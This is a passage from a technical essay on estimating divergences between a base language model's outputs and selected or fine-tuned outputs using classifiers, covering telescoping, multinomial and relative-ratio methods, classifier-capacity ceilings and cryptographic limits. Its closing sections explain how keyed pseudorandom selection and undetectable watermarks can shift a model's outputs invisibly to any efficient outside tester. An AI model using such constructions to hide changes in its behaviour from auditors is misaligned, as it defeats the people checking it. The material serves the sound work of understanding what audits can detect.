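Estimates from a single classifier also tend to level off. In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) compared several methods on normal distributions with known divergences. The last two columns of the table show results for methods described below.

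| Test | True value (nats) | Single classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 1 dimension, further apart | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 dimensions, same means | 20 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 40 dimensions, different means | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 320 dimensions, same means | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 320 dimensions, different means | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

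The single classifier gave estimates between 20 and 29 nats for every true value from 80 to 356. A likely reason is that the logistic loss is nearly flat at large logits. A selected output with a logit of 20 adds only two billionths of a nat to the loss, so training has almost no effect on logits beyond that. An estimate of about 20 nats from a single classifier therefore indicates only that the divergence is large.

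### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues replace one easy classification problem with several harder ones. Telescoping density-ratio estimation puts a chain of intermediate distributions, or waymarks, between p and q, and uses the identity

p/q = (p/m₁) × (m₁/m₂) × … × (m_K/q).

1. Create samples for each waymark. For continuous data, they take a weighted sum of a sample from p and a sample from q, and shift the weights gradually along the chain. For discrete data, they take some coordinates from one sample and the rest from the other.
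2. Train a classifier on each neighbouring pair. The classifiers can share most of one network.
3. For a given output, add up the logits of all the classifiers. The sum estimates ln r.

On the test problem with the very narrow distribution, telescoping gave a better estimate with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. It also estimated a mutual information of about 80 nats between variables with 320 dimensions in total, whereas a single classifier was already failing at 20 nats.

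Neither way of making waymarks suits text very well, because combining half the words of one response with half the words of another produces gibberish that neither model would write. Selection offers more natural waymarks, such as best-of-2, best-of-4 and best-of-8 for best-of-16. The ratio between best-of-2n and best-of-n is 2uⁿ, where u is the base quantile of the score, so it never exceeds 2, and the KL of each step is only ln 2 − ½, or 0.19 nats. The four log-ratios add up to 4 ln 2 + 15 ln u, which is the correct ln r. For a fine-tuned model, checkpoints saved during training could play the same role, but an outside tester usually has access to neither the checkpoints nor the intermediate selections.

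The weakness is in the third step. Each classifier trains on two neighbouring distributions, but the sum needs its logit for outputs from p, which may be nothing like its training data. Srivastava and colleagues showed this with two narrow normal distributions and three waymarks between them. Each of the four classifiers was accurate on its own training distributions and inaccurate on samples from p and q, and the combined ratio was wrong. (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann are all among the authors of this criticism. Their original paper had mentioned the mismatch but had not found it to be a problem.)

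The same thing would happen in a long best-of-n chain. Half of all best-of-1,024 outputs come from the top 0.07% of base outputs. The first classifier in the chain, which compares best-of-2 with the base, has hardly any training data from that region, yet its logit counts as much as any other. In this example the ratio is smooth near the top, so a simple model would extrapolate correctly, but we have much less reason to expect that with raw text.

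### Multinomial classification

Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to sort samples into all the distributions at once: p, q and one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap with both. The network gives each class c a score h_c(x). With equal class sizes, the probability of a class is proportional to exp(h_c), and at the optimum it is also proportional to that class's density. So

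ln r(x) = h_p(x) − h_q(x),

and the auxiliary scores drop out. Their purpose is to supply training data in the empty region between p and q, where a two-class classifier can take almost any value at no cost. All the scores train on samples from every distribution, which removes the mismatch that affects telescoping.

The results in the table are impressive, but the method doesn't give a lower bound, since it estimated 120 nats where the true value was 100. Srivastava and colleagues note that they have no bounds on the error and that the choice of auxiliary distribution matters a great deal. The tests also favoured the method, because ln r is exactly quadratic when p and q are both normal, and their classifier used quadratic functions. It still did fairly well when ln r was only approximately quadratic. For example, with heavier-tailed distributions in 320 dimensions, it estimated 114 nats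 where the true value was 103.

The two papers disagree about how well telescoping works on a more realistic task with grids of handwritten characters. Rhodes and colleagues reported that a simple classifier identified the characters from the learned features with more than 97% accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues got 91% and 85% from telescoping on two versions of that task, and almost 100% from their own method. The performance of telescoping apparently depends quite a lot on how it is implemented.

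### Infinitesimal steps

Researchers have since taken the number of waymarks to infinity. Let p_t be a smooth path of distributions from q at t = 0 to p at t = 1. Then

ln r(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂/∂t) ln p_t(x) dt.

A network learns the time score, which is the rate at which the log-density at x changes along the path. Integrating the time score gives the log-ratio. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) reduces computation by approximating the whole integral in a single step.

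Any smooth path gives the correct answer in theory, but different paths give noticeably different answers in practice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimum Variance Path Principle*, trace this to the training loss. The ideal loss equals the computable loss plus the variance of the true time score along the path. Earlier methods fixed the path in advance and ignored this variance. Chen and colleagues learn a path that makes it small, which improved accuracy in their experiments. Their error bound still contains a factor of e^L, where L is a smoothness constant that is unknown for real data. These paths also require continuous data, so they don't apply directly to text.

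Another approach uses an invertible network to map both distributions into a simpler space and trains the classifier there. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) lists it among the current ways of bridging the gap, along with intermediate distributions and time scores. But Srivastava and colleagues point out that an invertible map leaves the density ratio of every output unchanged, so it can't bring p and q closer together. In their tests, it gave estimates between 9 and 15 nats when the true values ranged from 20 to 356.

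Scoring unfamiliar outputs remains a problem. Amalanshu and colleagues note that intermediate steps help during training, but that the gap between the distributions still affects accuracy when the finished estimator scores new data. They partly remedy this by routing the path through the distribution whose outputs will be scored, which reduced errors in tests that included models of text, images and physics data.

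The method in *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) works poorly when distributions barely overlap. The paper suggests a check that also works for classifiers, which is to plot one histogram of estimated log-ratios for the selected outputs and another for the base outputs. If the histograms are far apart with nothing in between, the estimate depends on extrapolation.

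### Relative ratios

We can also give up on r and estimate a ratio that can't become large. The relative density ratio compares p with a mixture:

p(x) / [α p(x) + (1 − α) q(x)].

It never exceeds 1/α. With α = ½ it is 2D, which the previous section mentioned as a remedy for poor overlap.

Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, use the relative density ratio to compare generated data with real data. They summarize it by the squared Hellinger distance between p and the equal mixture of p and q, an f-divergence that can't exceed 0.293. In one test they trained a network on 1,000 samples from each of two normal distributions with means 8 apart. Their estimate was almost exactly this maximum, as it should be for distributions that hardly overlap. When they trained the same network on the ordinary ratio, the estimated Hellinger distance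 between p and q was far too low.

In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) use the relative density ratio to train language models on responses that people liked and disliked. An earlier method used the ordinary ratio between the two kinds of response, which can diverge and make training unstable. They tested their method on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, two families of open-weight models.

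However, the relative ratio gives the KL from p to the mixture instead of the KL from p to q. With α = ½, the KL to the mixture is about 0.69 nats whether the KL from p to q is 20 or 200. It can't exceed ln(1/α), so a smaller α raises the limit. With α = 1/N, the mixture is the q̃ from the proof and the limit is ln N, which is also the highest bound that N samples can guarantee.

### Why the theorem still holds

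Several of these methods have produced accurate estimates far above ln N. This doesn't contradict McAllester and Stratos, because their theorem limits only methods valid for every pair of distributions.

Suppose that a method correctly estimates a KL of 80 nats from 100,000 base samples. If we replace q with q̃, then in 37% of cases the samples will look just as they did before, and the method will again give 80 nats, although the true value is now at most 11.5. We can therefore trust the estimate only if we have another reason to believe that the base distribution is q rather than q̃. In the tests on normal distributions, that reason was the known shape of the densities. If we know that both are normal, a few thousand samples give the means and variances accurately, and we can calculate the KL from a formula however large it is. Telescoping and time scores rely on the log-ratio being smooth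 where there are no data. Xu and colleagues also assume smoothness to prove convergence rates for neural networks, and for the ordinary ratio they assume an upper limit on the ratio as well.

For language models, q̃ is a realistic possibility. Base models occasionally produce the kinds of output that selection makes common, and a behaviour that appears once in a million base responses will be missing from almost any sample. An extrapolated ratio could then be wrong by many orders of magnitude for those outputs.

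The theorem applies only if samples are the sole source of information about q, so access to the base model's token probabilities avoids the problem. McAllester and Stratos also suggest estimating large values of mutual information by estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. This estimate has no guarantee, and it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

A tester who has only samples and needs a guaranteed lower bound on the KL between full responses can estimate the KL between their first 50 tokens, which is never larger, by the data-processing inequality. At 0.05 nats per token, the KL for those 50 tokens is about 2.5 nats, which a few thousand samples can support if the classifier is good enough. The bound would be valid but far below the true value if the KL between the full responses is 20 nats.

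## Classifier capacity as a ceiling on the measured divergence

Unlimited samples would remove the limits in the previous section but wouldn't improve the classifier. If a classifier never receives the part of an output that selection acted on, or can't learn to recognize it, it will miss that part of the difference between p and q no matter how long it trains.

The variational form from the third section lets us define how much it misses. An f-divergence is the largest value of E_p[T] − E_q[f*(T)] over all functions T. A real classifier can produce only functions in some class F, such as those that one network can compute with different weights. The restricted divergence is the largest value within that class:

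D_F(p‖q) = sup over T in F of (E_p[T] − E_q[f*(T)]).

A maximum over fewer functions can't be larger, so, apart from sampling error,

measured lower bound ≤ D_F(p‖q) ≤ D_f(p‖q).

More training data can bring the measured value up toward D_F, but D_F itself depends only on the two distributions and the class. (A miscalibrated plug-in estimate can exceed D_F, but only because it isn't a lower bound.)

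The function class F depends on the classifier's input as well as its architecture. If the input is cut off at 512 tokens, no function in F can depend on later tokens. If a frozen embedding maps two texts to the same vector, no network that takes only the embedding as input can distinguish them.

### Best-of-16 with part of the score

Suppose a classifier for best-of-16 sees only whether each output's score is in the top half of base outputs. Under the base distribution q, half the outputs are in the top half. Under the selected distribution p, all but one in 65,536 are, because an output from the bottom half wins only if all 16 draws come from there. At best, the classifier can estimate a ratio p/q of about 2 for the top half and 0.00003 for the bottom half. The KL between these two-outcome distributions is 0.693 nats, so with more samples the estimate would converge to 0.693 rather than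 to the true KL of 1.835.

If the classifier receives only features that are unrelated to the score, r averages 1 at every value of those features. The features then have the same distribution under p and q, so the measured divergence is zero. This would happen, for example, if the classifier received only the topic of each response and responses on every topic scored equally well.

The table adds two classifiers that receive the score in equal bands.

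| Input to the classifier | KL (nats) | χ² | Total variation | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 1.835 | 7.26 | 0.779 | 16 |
| Ten bands | 1.73 | 5.89 | 0.772 | 8.1 |
| Four bands | 1.33 | 2.92 | 0.740 | 4.0 |
| Top or bottom half | 0.693 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 2.0 |
| Unrelated features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Total variation is affected least, because it depends only on which outputs have a ratio above 1. With ten bands, its estimate is within 1% of the true value, although the highest estimated ratio is only half the true maximum.

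The classifier's input matters more here than the exact form of its function. The true logit is linear in ln u, where u is the base quantile of the score. If the classifier's logit is linear in u instead, its best Donsker–Varadhan bound is ln 17 − 1, or 1.833 nats, which is only 0.002 below the true divergence.

We can't detect any of these shortfalls from the held-out loss. A filter that discards the bottom half of base outputs has a true KL of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and a perfect classifier for it has a held-out cross-entropy of 0.477 and an accuracy of 75%. The top-half classifier gets the same three numbers on best-of-16. It is also perfectly calibrated, and its estimated ratios average 1 over base outputs. We therefore can't use these results to distinguish a perfect classifier with weak selection from a poor classifier with stronger selection.

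The reweighting check from the second section would reveal the problem, but only if we used it to check the score. Base outputs reweighted with the top-half classifier have an average score quantile of 0.75, while selected outputs average 0.941.

The error could be dangerous. If bad outputs make up 0.1% of the base distribution, a maximum ratio of 2 would imply that they make up at most 0.2% after selection. The true worst case, calculated in the first section, is 1.59%.

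### Fixed lists that a network can't recognize

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves that a network's size limits what it can detect. A GAN's generator need not be close to the real distribution even when the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.

Let q be any distribution, and let p be a list of m samples from q, each equally likely. If q is a language model with an enormous range of possible responses, p is a system that only ever gives one of m canned responses. Arora and colleagues show that if m is at least a constant times

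k ln(Lk/ε)/ε²,

then with high probability no discriminator in a class with k parameters has an average output under p that differs from its average under q by more than ε. Here L limits how fast a discriminator's output can change as its parameters change. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, a list of k/ε² responses is enough.

The proof idea is that a network with k parameters can't behave in very many different ways:

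1. Cover the space of parameters with a grid fine enough that every network behaves almost like one on the grid. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about k ln(Lk/ε).
2. For any one network, the probability that its average over m random samples is off by more than ε falls exponentially with mε².
3. Once mε² is well above k ln(Lk/ε), this probability is so small that, even added up over the whole grid, it is negligible. A random list therefore misleads every network in the class at once.

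The result holds however many samples from p and q the classifier is trained on, because it covers every setting of the classifier's parameters, including the best one.

For a network with 100 million parameters and ε = 0.1, the list has about ten billion responses. A classifier that guesses "selected" with probability D(x) would then be right at most 55% of the time, even though the two distributions are very different. If a typical response has probability e^−100 under q, its probability under p is one in ten billion, or e^−23, so the KL divergence is 77 nats and the total variation distance is almost 1.

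The network could memorize a much shorter list. If p consisted of 1,000 responses, all of them would soon appear in the training data, and the classifier could recognize them in the test set.

The theorem requires a bounded loss that doesn't change too steeply, and the logistic loss violates both conditions when D is near 0 or 1. Arora and colleagues note that GAN training often replaces ln D with ln(δ + (1 − δ)D) for a small δ, which satisfies both. The KL bounds contain an exponential of T, so the theorem covers them only if the class also limits T.

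A test for exact repeats would catch the canned responses. Among about 118,000 outputs drawn from a list of ten billion, the chance of a repeat is 50%, as in the birthday problem. Long responses drawn independently from q would essentially never repeat. A classifier that judges one output at a time can't detect repeats, because that requires comparing outputs with each other.

### The trade-off between discrimination and generalization

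*On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proves a result that at first seems to contradict this: even networks with a single neuron are discriminative. A class of functions is discriminative if its restricted distance, the largest difference between E_p[T] and E_q[T] over all T in the class, is zero only when p and q are identical.

Suppose that every T in the class has the same average under p and q. Then every weighted sum of these functions does too. If such sums can approximate any bounded continuous function, then every bounded continuous function has the same average under p and q, so p and q are the same distribution. A weighted sum of single neurons is a network with one hidden layer, and such networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. With ReLU neurons, which output max(0, w·x + b), they can do this even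 if the weights w and b are bounded.

The two results are compatible because a restricted distance can be positive and still tiny. Zhang and colleagues point out that a discriminative class can give a small distance for distributions that are very different by standard measures. Best-of-16 is a mild example. Suppose the class contains only single neurons of the form max(0, u − b), with b between 0 and 1. The largest difference in average output is 0.441, at b = 0, whereas total variation is 0.779, so the class detects the selection but underestimates its size.

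A larger class never gives a smaller distance, but if we allow every possible function, the classifier can memorize the samples we use to find T, as the third section explained. Arora and colleagues show that the JS divergence between a high-dimensional normal distribution and any finite sample from it is always ln 2, the maximum. The unrestricted JS divergence between the samples therefore contains no information about the distributions they came from.

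A small class avoids this. Once there are about k/ε² samples, the restricted distance between the samples is within ε of the restricted distance between the distributions. Zhang and colleagues extend this analysis to other measures, including KL. Their KL bound seems to require that the log density ratio exist and be a weighted sum of functions in the class. In best-of-16, a class that includes ln u meets this condition, but a class that includes only the top-half indicator does not.

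The networks people use on text are too large for these guarantees to apply at typical sample sizes. At ε = 0.1, a network with 100 million parameters needs about ten billion samples, but studies of text typically have thousands or at most a few million. Testing on held-out data shows whether such a network has generalized, but not which differences between the two distributions it has missed.

### How much language-model classifiers miss

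Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which language model wrote a text (see the second section). When the two sources are equally common, total variation is at least 2 × accuracy − 1, which gives the following lower bounds for some of their model pairs.

| Pair | Accuracy | Total variation, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Base Llama 3.1-8B and base Gemma 2-9B | 98.3% | 0.97 |
| Base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 96.8% | 0.94 |
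| Base Llama 3.1-8B and base Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7% | 0.63 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B | 63.1% | 0.26 |
| Llama and Gemma after fine-tuning on the same ChatGPT dialogues | 59.8% | 0.20 |
| Llama, most likely token each time and random sampling | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Llama, random sampling and top-k sampling | 50.0% | 0 |

If each test used 1,000 outputs per source, as in their main experiments, sampling error is about ±0.04 for the floors near 0.2.

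The difference in the second row, between the base and tuned versions of Qwen, may not come only from tuning. In the main experiments, base models continued web pages, with a sampling temperature of 0.6 and a repetition penalty, while instruction-tuned models answered prompts from a set of dialogues and always chose the most likely token. Sun and colleagues don't say whether they matched these conditions when they compared the two versions of Qwen. If they didn't, the floor of 0.94 is still valid for the two collections of text, but some of the difference comes from the prompts and sampling settings.

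The sixth row is the clearest case of a ceiling. As noted in the second section, random sampling seldom reproduces the one response that greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely token) gives to a prompt. Suppose the response is 300 tokens long and random sampling would choose each token with a probability of about 0.8. It would then produce the whole response with a probability of about 0.8^300, or e^−67. For that prompt, the KL from greedy decoding to sampling is about 67 nats, and total variation is almost exactly 1. The classifier's floor on total variation is 0.19, which guarantees a KL of only 0.07 nats.

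The classifier's input was the first 512 tokens of the response, apparently without the prompt. Including the prompt would help only if the classifier could predict Llama's most likely response to it, which amounts to imitating Llama. Anyone who can run Llama can much more easily check whether every token is the model's most likely one, as it is in a greedy response. Someone without access to the model's probabilities could request two responses to the same prompt and check whether they are identical. This is the birthday test again, and it works for the same reason, since greedy decoding restricts the model to a list with one response per prompt.

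They fine-tuned five pretrained text models as classifiers, from ELMo and BERT (both 2018) to LLM2vec (2024), which turns a large language model into a text encoder. The choice of network mattered more on base models than on instruction-tuned ones. Four-way accuracy ranged from 89.8% to 96.3% on instruction-tuned models, but from 66.0% with BERT to 87.3% with LLM2vec on base models. BERT's good results on instruction-tuned models therefore did not indicate how much it would miss on base models.

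BERT scores low on base models even though the text contains enough information for a higher score. When Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, LLM2vec still got 68.3%, slightly better than BERT did with the original text. Shuffling the letters reduced LLM2vec's score to 38.9%. That is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and no classifier could do much better on shuffled letters if the models' letter frequencies are nearly the same, as they appear to be.

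More than two sources require a different conversion. Suppose a classifier sorts equal numbers of outputs from N sources with accuracy A. Averaged over the sources, it gives a source's label to that source's own outputs with probability A, and to outputs from the equal mixture of all N sources with probability 1/N. The average total variation between a source and the mixture is therefore at least A − 1/N. This average can't exceed 1 − 1/N, which it reaches only when the sources don't overlap.

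Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, provide a more closely matched comparison. They gave six base models, each with about seven billion parameters, the first 50 characters of the same million web pages and let them continue by ordinary random sampling. To identify which model wrote each continuation, they used a logistic regression on subword counts, which ignores word order, and DeBERTaV3, a pretrained transformer. The classifiers' input included the prompts, but these couldn't reveal the source because all the models had the same ones.

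| Sources | Classifier | Accuracy | Average total variation from the mixture, at least | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four base models (Sun and colleagues) | BERT | 66.0% | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| The same four | GPT-2 | 80.2% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| The same four | LLM2vec | 87.3% | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Six base models (Suzuki and colleagues) | Subword counts | 49.2% | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| The same six | DeBERTaV3 | 85.0% | 0.68 | 0.83 |
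| Three models with different random seeds (Suzuki and colleagues) | Subword counts | 44.5% | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| The same three | DeBERTaV3 | 46.1% | 0.13 | 0.67 |

With six models, the subword classifier detects less than half the divergence that DeBERTaV3 detects on the same text. Both classifiers' accuracies rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training samples per model, over a range from 1,000 to a million. DeBERTaV3's accuracy of 85.0% is therefore unlikely to be its limit.

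The last two rows come from models that Suzuki and colleagues trained themselves, with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. The two classifiers give nearly the same estimates, which suggests that the models differ mostly in how often they use particular words. That may be right, but both classifiers could be failing to detect the same differences. If the models' next-token distributions differ by an average of only 0.02 nats, the KL over 512 tokens is about 10 nats, and total variation would be far above either classifier's estimate. Anyone with the models could check this by computing the token probabilities.

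### Classifiers and clusters in MAUVE

MAUVE is a family of scores for comparing generated text with human text. In *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023) computed these scores from f-divergences between each distribution and mixtures of the two. They tested several ways of estimating the divergences, including a classifier, on web text written by people and by GPT-2 models of four sizes.

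Their classifier is a logistic regression on frozen embeddings from a language model. They chose this limited class because earlier work on images had found that neural networks applied to raw pixels used artefacts to separate real from generated images perfectly, which made the estimated density ratios useless. A small class can therefore avoid saturation, but it also lowers the ceiling on the measured divergence.

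The default estimator in MAUVE groups the embeddings into clusters (500 in these tests) and compares how often each distribution falls in each cluster. This also has a ceiling, since differences within a cluster don't count, just as differences within a score band didn't count in best-of-16. With too many clusters, though, each has too few samples. Pillutla and colleagues show that, for one of their scores, the total error with k clusters and n samples is at most of order

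√(k/n) + k/n + 1/k,

up to logarithmic factors. The last term is the loss from clustering, and the others come from sampling. The best k in this formula grows like the cube root of n, so it takes about eight times as many samples to justify twice as many clusters.

All the estimators ranked the GPT-2 models similarly, and the classifier's ranking had a 0.979 correlation with the clustering one. But the classifier missed one known result, that people preferred the small model's text to the medium model's under ordinary random sampling. It also tied two sampling settings that clustering separated. Pillutla and colleagues recommend clustering as the default, partly because it needs little tuning.

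This is evidence about ranking, which is easier than measuring a divergence. An estimator that always found a third of the true value would rank every model correctly. In their tests of different embeddings, scores from GloVe agreed with human judgements slightly better than scores from GPT-2's own embeddings did (a correlation of 0.93 against 0.86). GloVe, an older method, gives each word a fixed vector, and averaging these vectors discards word order. Shuffling the words of every response therefore wouldn't change the GloVe score at all, although the text would be gibberish and its total variation from the original would be close to 1.

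### Ways to look for the ceiling

The simplest test is to train a stronger classifier on the same data. If its held-out bound is clearly higher, the weaker classifier missed some of the difference between the two distributions. For example, *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025) uses both a word-count classifier and a small transformer to check each method of generating text that matches an author's writing. The generated text is used to test whether a language model had trained on that author's work.

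The reported AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random text of one kind above a random text of the other. At any threshold, the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, so that distance is at least 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)).

| Method of generation | AUC, word counts | AUC, transformer | Total variation, at least (word counts) | Total variation, at least (transformer) |
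|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing by GPT-4 | 76.2% | 99.0% | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Training a model to prefer natural text | 50.2% | 58.9% | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Completing the author's own sentences | 50.0% | 52.2% | 0 | 0.02 |

With word counts alone, the second method would have looked as good as the third.

A larger network doesn't always help. Zhao and colleagues compared six transformer classifiers, and a two-layer network trained from scratch had the highest AUC, 53.3%. A fine-tuned Llama 3 with eight billion parameters got 53.2%, and BERT got 51.2%. The researchers attribute this to the larger networks overfitting, since they assumed that an author could supply only a limited amount of text for training.

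So it also makes sense to vary the amount of data, training the same classifier on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 outputs and plotting the held-out bound. If the bound is still rising, as in the experiments by Suzuki and colleagues, the classifier hasn't reached its restricted divergence. If it levels off, the classifier has probably learned what it can. Sun and colleagues saw their accuracy level off at about 10,000 samples per model. The validation set should determine which classifier to report, for the reasons given in the third section.

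We can also test the procedure on a shift of known size, such as the best-of-16 test from the fourth section. The estimate should be about 1.8 nats for any scoring rule without ties, so it is worth trying several rules, from easy ones such as length to harder ones such as how well an argument holds together. If the procedure recovers 1.8 nats for length but only 0.1 for argument quality, it has a low ceiling for selection on argument quality. A low reading on a real system would then not be evidence that this kind of selection was weak.

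Shifts in total variation are even easier to create. Shuffling the words in a random 10% of responses changes total variation by almost exactly 0.10, so the best possible accuracy is 55%. A classifier based on averaged GloVe vectors would get 50%.

Pairs of open-weight models provide a more realistic test, because their token probabilities give the exact log-ratio for each response. We can plot the classifier's logit against the exact value and see which responses it gets wrong. The two models' distributions shouldn't be too far apart, or the sampling problems in the previous section will hide the effect of capacity. We can control the distance by truncating the responses, as in that section, for example to their first 20, 50 and 100 tokens, and see at what length the classifier's estimate starts to fall below the exact divergence. Two temperatures of the same model would be a particularly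 demanding pair. Sun and colleagues got only 37.9% accuracy in a five-way test of temperatures from 0 to 1, where guessing gives 20%.

These tests can reveal a ceiling but cannot rule one out. A classifier that detects planted shifts may still miss shifts of other kinds, and classifiers that agree may share a limitation. On the four base models, for example, ELMo, BERT and T5 scored 69.8%, 66.0% and 67.9%. Because these networks are quite different, someone who had tried only those three could reasonably have concluded that about 70% was the maximum, but GPT-2 scored 80.2% and LLM2vec 87.3%.

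As classifier capacity grows, the measured divergence can also stay flat and then jump. Suppose that a filter keeps only correct answers to a set of hard calculations, and that 20% of base answers are correct. The true KL is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. If correct and incorrect answers have the same length, wording and layout, the measured value is zero for any classifier that can't do the calculations, whatever its size, and 1.61 for one that can. The value may not rise gradually in between, so there may be no sign that a better classifier would detect a difference. For some properties, no efficient classifier could detect one.

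## Shifts that no efficient classifier can detect

A better classifier may detect a shift that a weaker one misses, but some pairs of distributions look the same to every classifier that runs in a feasible amount of time, even if they hardly overlap. Cryptographers create such pairs on purpose and have defined precisely what it means for a difference to be undetectable.

### Computational indistinguishability

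Cryptographers describe the strength of a construction by a security parameter λ, such as the length of a secret key in bits. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ. A quantity is negligible if, for every positive polynomial p, it eventually falls below 1/p(λ), as 2^(−λ) does.

Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient algorithm A that answers 1 or 0, the difference

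|Pr_p[A(x) = 1] − Pr_q[A(x) = 1]|

is negligible. This difference is the algorithm's advantage. With balanced classes, an advantage of ε corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + ε)/2. If we allow every possible algorithm, the largest advantage is the total variation. If we allow only efficient ones, it can be almost zero even when total variation is almost 1.

The definition concerns one output at a time, but it also limits procedures that use many. Suppose an estimator behaves differently on N outputs from p than on N outputs from q. Replace the outputs from p with outputs from q, one at a time. At least one of these N replacements must account for 1/N of the change or more, so the estimator, with the other outputs filled in, is a test for a single output. If every such test has a negligible advantage, and N is no more than polynomial in λ, the whole change is negligible too. (This assumes that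 samples from both distributions are easy to produce.)

Training a classifier and computing a divergence from its logits is one such procedure. Its results on samples from p and q are practically the same as on two sets of samples from q, where the true divergence is zero.

### The pseudorandom-generator argument

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient, deterministic function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. It is secure if its outputs are computationally indistinguishable from uniformly random strings of the same length. Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues (2021), in *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights*, use one to show that no efficient method can estimate density ratios accurately for all distributions:

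1. Let q be the uniform distribution on strings of d bits.
2. In one case, p is the same as q, so the ratio is 1 for every string.
3. In the other case, p is the distribution of a secure generator's outputs. The generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all strings, so the ones it does produce have ratios exponentially large in d.
4. No efficient algorithm can tell from samples which case it is in.
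5. An efficient estimator must therefore give about the same ratios in both cases, so in at least one of them it is exponentially wrong.

The fourth step assumes that secure generators exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

Suppose a generator turns each 128-bit seed into a different 1,000-bit string. Each possible output then has probability 2^(−128) under p and 2^(−1000) under q. The ratio is 2^872, so the KL divergence is 872 bits, or 604 nats. Total variation is almost exactly 1, so a perfect classifier would make practically no mistakes, but an efficient classifier would be right about half the time, and its estimate of the divergence would be near zero.

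The perfect classifier runs the generator on every seed and checks whether any of them produces the given string. At a billion billion seeds per second, this would take about ten trillion years.

### Best-of-16 with a secret score

A divergence of 604 nats is also far larger than any realistic number of samples could guarantee, by the ln N theorem in the fifth section. But even a small divergence can be impossible for an efficient classifier to detect, as a variant of the running example shows.

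A pseudorandom function takes an input and a secret key and returns a number. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function from a truly random one, even by choosing inputs and seeing the results. If a developer draws 16 base outputs, scores each with such a function and keeps the one with the highest score, this is ordinary best-of-16 for any fixed key, so the KL is still 1.835 nats.

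An efficient observer without the key would not notice the selection. If the scores came from a truly random function and no output appeared twice among all the candidates, each score would be an independent random number unrelated to the text. The winner would then be a random pick from 16 independent draws from q, which is itself a draw from q. Replacing the random function with a pseudorandom one changes what an efficient observer sees by only a negligible amount.

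This argument has two conditions. First, the base outputs must be varied enough that repeats almost never occur. Selecting a million outputs with best-of-16 draws 16 million candidates, which form about 10^14 pairs. If two base outputs coincide with a probability of 10^(−30), the chance of any repeat is about 10^(−16). But if a prompt has only two equally likely answers, the secret score always ranks the same one higher, so best-of-16 returns it 99.998% of the time, and a classifier can easily detect the shift.

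The second condition is that the function is secure and the key stays secret. Anyone with the key can compute the scores and classify outputs with the best possible accuracy, 89.0%.

The samples contain enough information to reveal the selection. About 60 selected outputs would be enough to identify a 128-bit key, because only the correct key would give nearly all of them high scores. But finding that key would mean trying up to 2^128 keys.

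This result still allows some assurance about safety. If an efficient test can recognize a certain kind of bad output, the secret selection changes how often that kind occurs by at most a negligible amount. Otherwise the test would distinguish p from q. The large increases in the first section's worst cases are possible here only for sets of outputs that no efficient test can recognize without the key.

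Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026) use keyed selection to watermark images in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*. Their method draws N candidates, gives each a code that depends on its content, and uses a secret score for each code to choose one. Averaged over keys, each candidate is chosen with probability 1/N, so a single output has exactly the base distribution. They call this property distortion-freeness.

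A guarantee about a single output is weaker than undetectability, which also covers many outputs made with the same key. Similar images share a code so that the watermark survives cropping or compression. As a result, a fixed key favours the same kinds of image every time. With 32 candidates, the key holder's detector had an AUC of 0.920 for a single image and 1.000 for sets of ten. Yossef and colleagues also show that a single-output detector's true positive rate is at most N times its false positive rate, where N is the number of candidates. This is the limit from the first section, p(B) ≤ M q(B), with M = N and B the set of outputs that the detector flags.

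### Undetectable watermarks for text

A watermark is a pattern in a model's outputs that someone with a key can detect. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) call a watermark undetectable if no efficient observer has more than a negligible advantage in telling whether a second system is the original model or the watermarked one. The observer may send any prompts to both the original model and the second system, and may choose each prompt after seeing the earlier responses.

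The simplest construction redraws the model's response until a secret function of the text gives b zeros in a row. With b = 4, about one response in 16 passes, so the density ratio is 16 for responses that pass and 0 for the rest, and the KL divergence is ln 16, or 2.77 nats. As in the proof above, if no response repeats, the function's values are fresh random numbers, so filtering on them leaves the visible distribution unchanged.

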